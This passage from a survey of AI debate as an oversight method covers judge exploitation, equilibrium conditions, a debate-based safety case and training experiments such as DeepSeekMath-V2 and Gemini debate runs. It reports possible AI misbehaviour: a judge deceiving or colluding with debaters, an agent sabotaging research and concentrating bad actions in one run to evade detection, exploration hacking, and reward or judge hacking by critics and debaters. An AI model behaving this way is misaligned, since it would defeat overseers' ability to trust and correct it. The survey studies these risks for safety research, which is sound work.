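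A model's systematic errors are easier for debaters to exploit than a person's. The same model judges every debate, so a trick that works once will probably work again, and debaters can easily try things out on it millions of times. Training reinforces whatever persuaded the judge, so debaters can learn to exploit its weaknesses without deliberately looking for them.

Models may also respond to arguments differently from people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding in its title and proposes using several judges at once. If the finding holds generally, experiments with weak model judges may understate how much debate can help a person.

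A different risk with a capable judge is that S might deliberately misrepresent H, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues, who raise this worry, would try to show that the judge is not capable of such deception, but they are unsure this argument will work for strong models. A weaker judge is less likely to deceive anyone, but debaters can fool it more easily.

Even a few wrong verdicts can lead to many wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who have to learn from verdicts what the judge accepts. Let *d* be the number of questions that the best learner gets wrong when every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, the number of wrong answers can grow in proportion to *k* × *d*. With *d* = 20 and 100 wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 2,000 wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, 100 wrong labels would cause only about 100 mistakes plus a smaller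 term, because the learner is told the answer after every question, whereas debaters see only verdicts on their own arguments. These are worst cases, and a real judge's errors may do less harm.

### What an equilibrium asks of training

Some kinds of equilibrium are harder for training to reach than others. Suppose Alice's work has two halves, and she can be honest or hide an error in either half. The table gives Alice's reward, and Bob's reward is the negative of hers.

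| Alice's strategy | Bob checks the first half | Bob checks the second half | Bob checks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error in the first half | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Error in the second half | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Checking both halves is a dominant strategy for Bob because no other strategy gives Alice a lower payoff in any row. He can learn it against any opponent, and once he has, Alice does best by being honest. Bob has this option in doubly-efficient debate because Alice must write out every step.

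Suppose Bob can check only one half. Neither choice is best against both lies, so it matters who commits first, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium. If Alice commits first, Bob checks whichever half contains her error, so she earns −1 by lying and 1 by being honest, and she is honest. If Bob commits first to checking the first half, she hides an error in the second and earns 2. If both learn at the same pace, they may cycle, with Alice moving the error each time Bob learns to check the half that contains it.

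Bob could also toss a coin. Either lie would then earn Alice (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 on average, so she would still do better by being honest. The random draws in Li and colleagues' protocol work similarly and don't require Bob to know Alice's strategy.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's estimates depend on Alice's strategy, so she has to commit to it first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise developers to update Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against a Bob who has nearly adapted to her current strategy.

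Their theorem about equilibria also shows how close training has to get. With ρ = 3 and five rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can count on an average reward of 1/3⁶, or 1/729 of the largest stake. To guarantee that she answers more than 95% of questions correctly, both debaters must come within

0.01/729 = 1/72,900

of the best reward they could get, again as a share of the largest stake. Developers who wanted to confirm this from Alice's average reward would need a very large sample. If her reward typically varies by a tenth of the largest stake from debate to debate, measuring the average that precisely takes about 7,290², or 53 million, debates. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so training might succeed with less precision, but then the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

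How developers score the debaters also matters. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly. Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The judge gives the true answer whatever Bob says if Alice uses the strong argument, but agrees with Bob if she uses the weak one. Alice starts with a random combination of answer and argument and changes it only when she loses.

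If Bob always agrees with Alice, there is a one-in-four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. In that case she wins every round and never changes, so the expected number of wrong answers over 1,000 rounds is at least 250. If Bob always disagrees, the expected number is at most 1.5.

A rule that scores Bob by his worst-case losses gives these two strategies the same score. In the worst case Alice is right and unbeatable every time, so Bob loses every round whatever he does. Ordinary training is less exposed to this problem, because it rewards Bob for the debates he actually wins. To tell the strategies apart, Lechner and colleagues count only the losses Bob could have avoided, a quantity called regret. But in another example, debaters who minimise regret get half the questions wrong, whereas two debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake.

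### Learning a game with too many moves

In a debate, a move can be any text the model could write. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, studied when players can learn such a game efficiently. They measured a player's regret, which is how much worse it did than if it had repeated the best single move every round. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

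Standard learning methods keep a score for every move. A message of 1,000 bits has *N* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so no computer could store the scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues assume instead that an AI system can find the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Earlier work had proved that exact best replies are not enough, because regret of order √*N* is unavoidable for an efficient method. If the system adds random noise to the rewards before choosing its reply, regret over *T* rounds grows only like

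√(*T* × ln *N*).

For 1,000-bit messages, ln *N* is about 693. Ignoring constant factors, average regret falls to 0.05 per round after 693/0.05², or about 277,000 rounds.

The next experiment tested whether noise helps in a debate. GPT-3.5 Turbo played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Only the debaters saw the passage. They argued for up to five rounds, and after each round the judge gave a probability for each answer. In the most successful version, each debater saw these probabilities with random noise added and also varied its wording at random. The judge chose the right answer more often in this version than in debates without noise (*p* = 0.045 on a one-sided test).

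This is weak evidence, since the sample was small and the experiment covered three kinds of noise. The models' weights did not change, so the experiment tested feedback within a conversation, not training. Lechner and colleagues point out that the theory behind the experiment assumes the equilibrium answer is correct and never requires the debaters to learn how the judge decides.

### A safety argument built on debate

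In 2025, Buhl and colleagues worked out what else developers would have to show before relying on debate. They sketched a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

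The developers train the agent with prover-estimator debate and continue training it while it works. Their argument has four main claims. The first divides into three parts and the second into two:

| Claim | Part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | Good strategies exist that the debaters can afford to compute | Theorem |
| | Training has settled, so that small changes no longer help either debater | Shrinking returns from training and a look at the outputs |
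| | The strategies it settled on are close to the best available | Weak theoretical evidence and methods not yet developed |
| Playing well means giving right answers | The debate gives nearly the same answers as a full examination of every argument | Theorem |
| | The full examination gives true answers | Theoretical arguments, trial debates and tests of the judge |
| The agent stays accurate in use | | Continued training, correctly set up |
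| A few errors can't cause a disaster | | Threat modelling and calculation |

The theorems supply two of these seven links, both only partly. The sketch requires that Bob need at most a polynomial factor more computation than Alice. The first theorem meets this requirement when the number of subclaims per round is fixed, but its bound grows exponentially with that number. The second theorem applies only to stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues have not filled in the evidence for stability.

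They acknowledge a major gap in showing that training settles on strategies close to the best available. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. But her reward would also stay the same if Bob kept holding back, so the test works only if the extra training can make him try harder.

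The full examination may also give wrong answers. Some truths about research may depend on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. A dishonest debater might use the same word with different meanings in different subclaims. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate can't.

The last link requires a limit on the number of bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The average run then contains 10 bad actions. If errors were independent, a run with 50 would almost never happen. But an agent that could choose when to err could behave perfectly in four runs and take 50 bad actions in the fifth, and still have the same average. Continued training would have to catch it during that fifth run. Buhl and colleagues also propose debating the finished paper several times and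 using it only if it passes every time.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this kind more generally. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly used it to justify a finished system. Buhl and colleagues say their argument is "not strong with current techniques" and present it as a guide to the research still needed.

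### Proofs, critics and critics of critics

Li and colleagues identify one case of large-scale training that resembles debate. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, with a second model to criticise them and a third to check the criticism.

They collected 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs that an earlier model produced. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with small gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof 0. The critic learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Its reward was

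1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

This reward let the critic earn full marks on a proof that deserved 0 by predicting 0 and inventing a flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the critic's reward by this model's rating, so an invented flaw could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's score predictions stayed as accurate as before.

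The proof writer also had to assess its own work. The proof's score made up 76% of the writer's reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment made up the other 24%. A writer that produced a worthless proof but correctly explained the flaw received 0.24 out of a possible 1, while one that called the same proof perfect received nothing.

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the scoring. The critic examined each proof many times, and the checking model voted on every flaw the critic reported. If enough reports of a flaw survived the vote, the proof received the lowest score those reports gave, and if none survived, it received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced all human scores, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts.

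For the hardest problems, the model kept 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

Mathematics suits this method well. A proof is already a complete written argument, which Alice has to produce in doubly-efficient debate. A critic can point to a particular line, and checking whether that line fails is easier than finding it. Trained mathematicians nearly always agree on whether it fails. If the text were a lease instead, the critic might object that a clause is unfair, and the model checking the critic would have to make the same judgment the critic did.

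Repeated checks protect only against flaws that the critic sometimes detects. If it detects a flaw 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of missing it all 64 times is about 0.1%. If it never detects that kind of flaw, the flawed proof gets a score of 1, and the next critic is trained on that wrong score.

The game also differs from the debates the theorems cover. Training rewards the critic for accuracy rather than for beating the proof writer, which removes a reason to make false objections. The critic reads the whole proof, so nothing narrows the dispute to one step.

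### Training debaters against a model judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class at Google DeepMind to play both debaters, with the smaller, weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. (In RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the rewards.) One debater, Alice, solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticised her solution. The judge then gave eight verdicts on whether her final answer was right, and her reward was the share in her favour. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

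| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads her solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Program compares her answer with the right one | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer-checking program. More importantly, training with Bob kept Alice's accuracy close to its peak. Without him, her accuracy fell after the peak while her reward kept rising, because she was learning to fool the judge. This stability is valuable on tasks without known answers, where developers can't see the peak and stop there.

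It also depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer, and he won almost every debate, including those in which Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce this kind of judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But the limit can keep Bob from explaining a real flaw clearly.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier problems. Alice's accuracy rose there too, but Bob learned to win with spurious criticism. Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model had already nearly mastered these problems, so its developers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

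Other experiments test debate without training the debaters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This fits the theorems, which all need a judge who can decide the leaf claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but every game worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

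None of these experiments narrows the dispute to one claim shown to the judge in isolation. The setup used by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to doubly-efficient debate, because Alice writes out a solution and Bob can name a flaw in it. But their judge reads the whole exchange and rules on the final answer, so a persuasive presentation can sway it even if every step would be easy to check.

The prover-estimator experiment by Guan and Hou splits claims repeatedly until it reaches a leaf, and it follows the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to update Bob more often than Alice. But Bob's training rewarded only accurate estimates, so the game was not zero-sum. The models that checked the claims were also much stronger than the debaters, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters. Guan and Hou report that the debaters settled into strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses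 or conveyed no useful information, so Alice probably never faced the near-perfect replies that a Stackelberg equilibrium requires.

So none of these experiments tests a protocol under the conditions of its theorem. Li and colleagues' protocol may be the easiest to test that way, because an ordinary program can make Bob's random draws and only Alice needs training.
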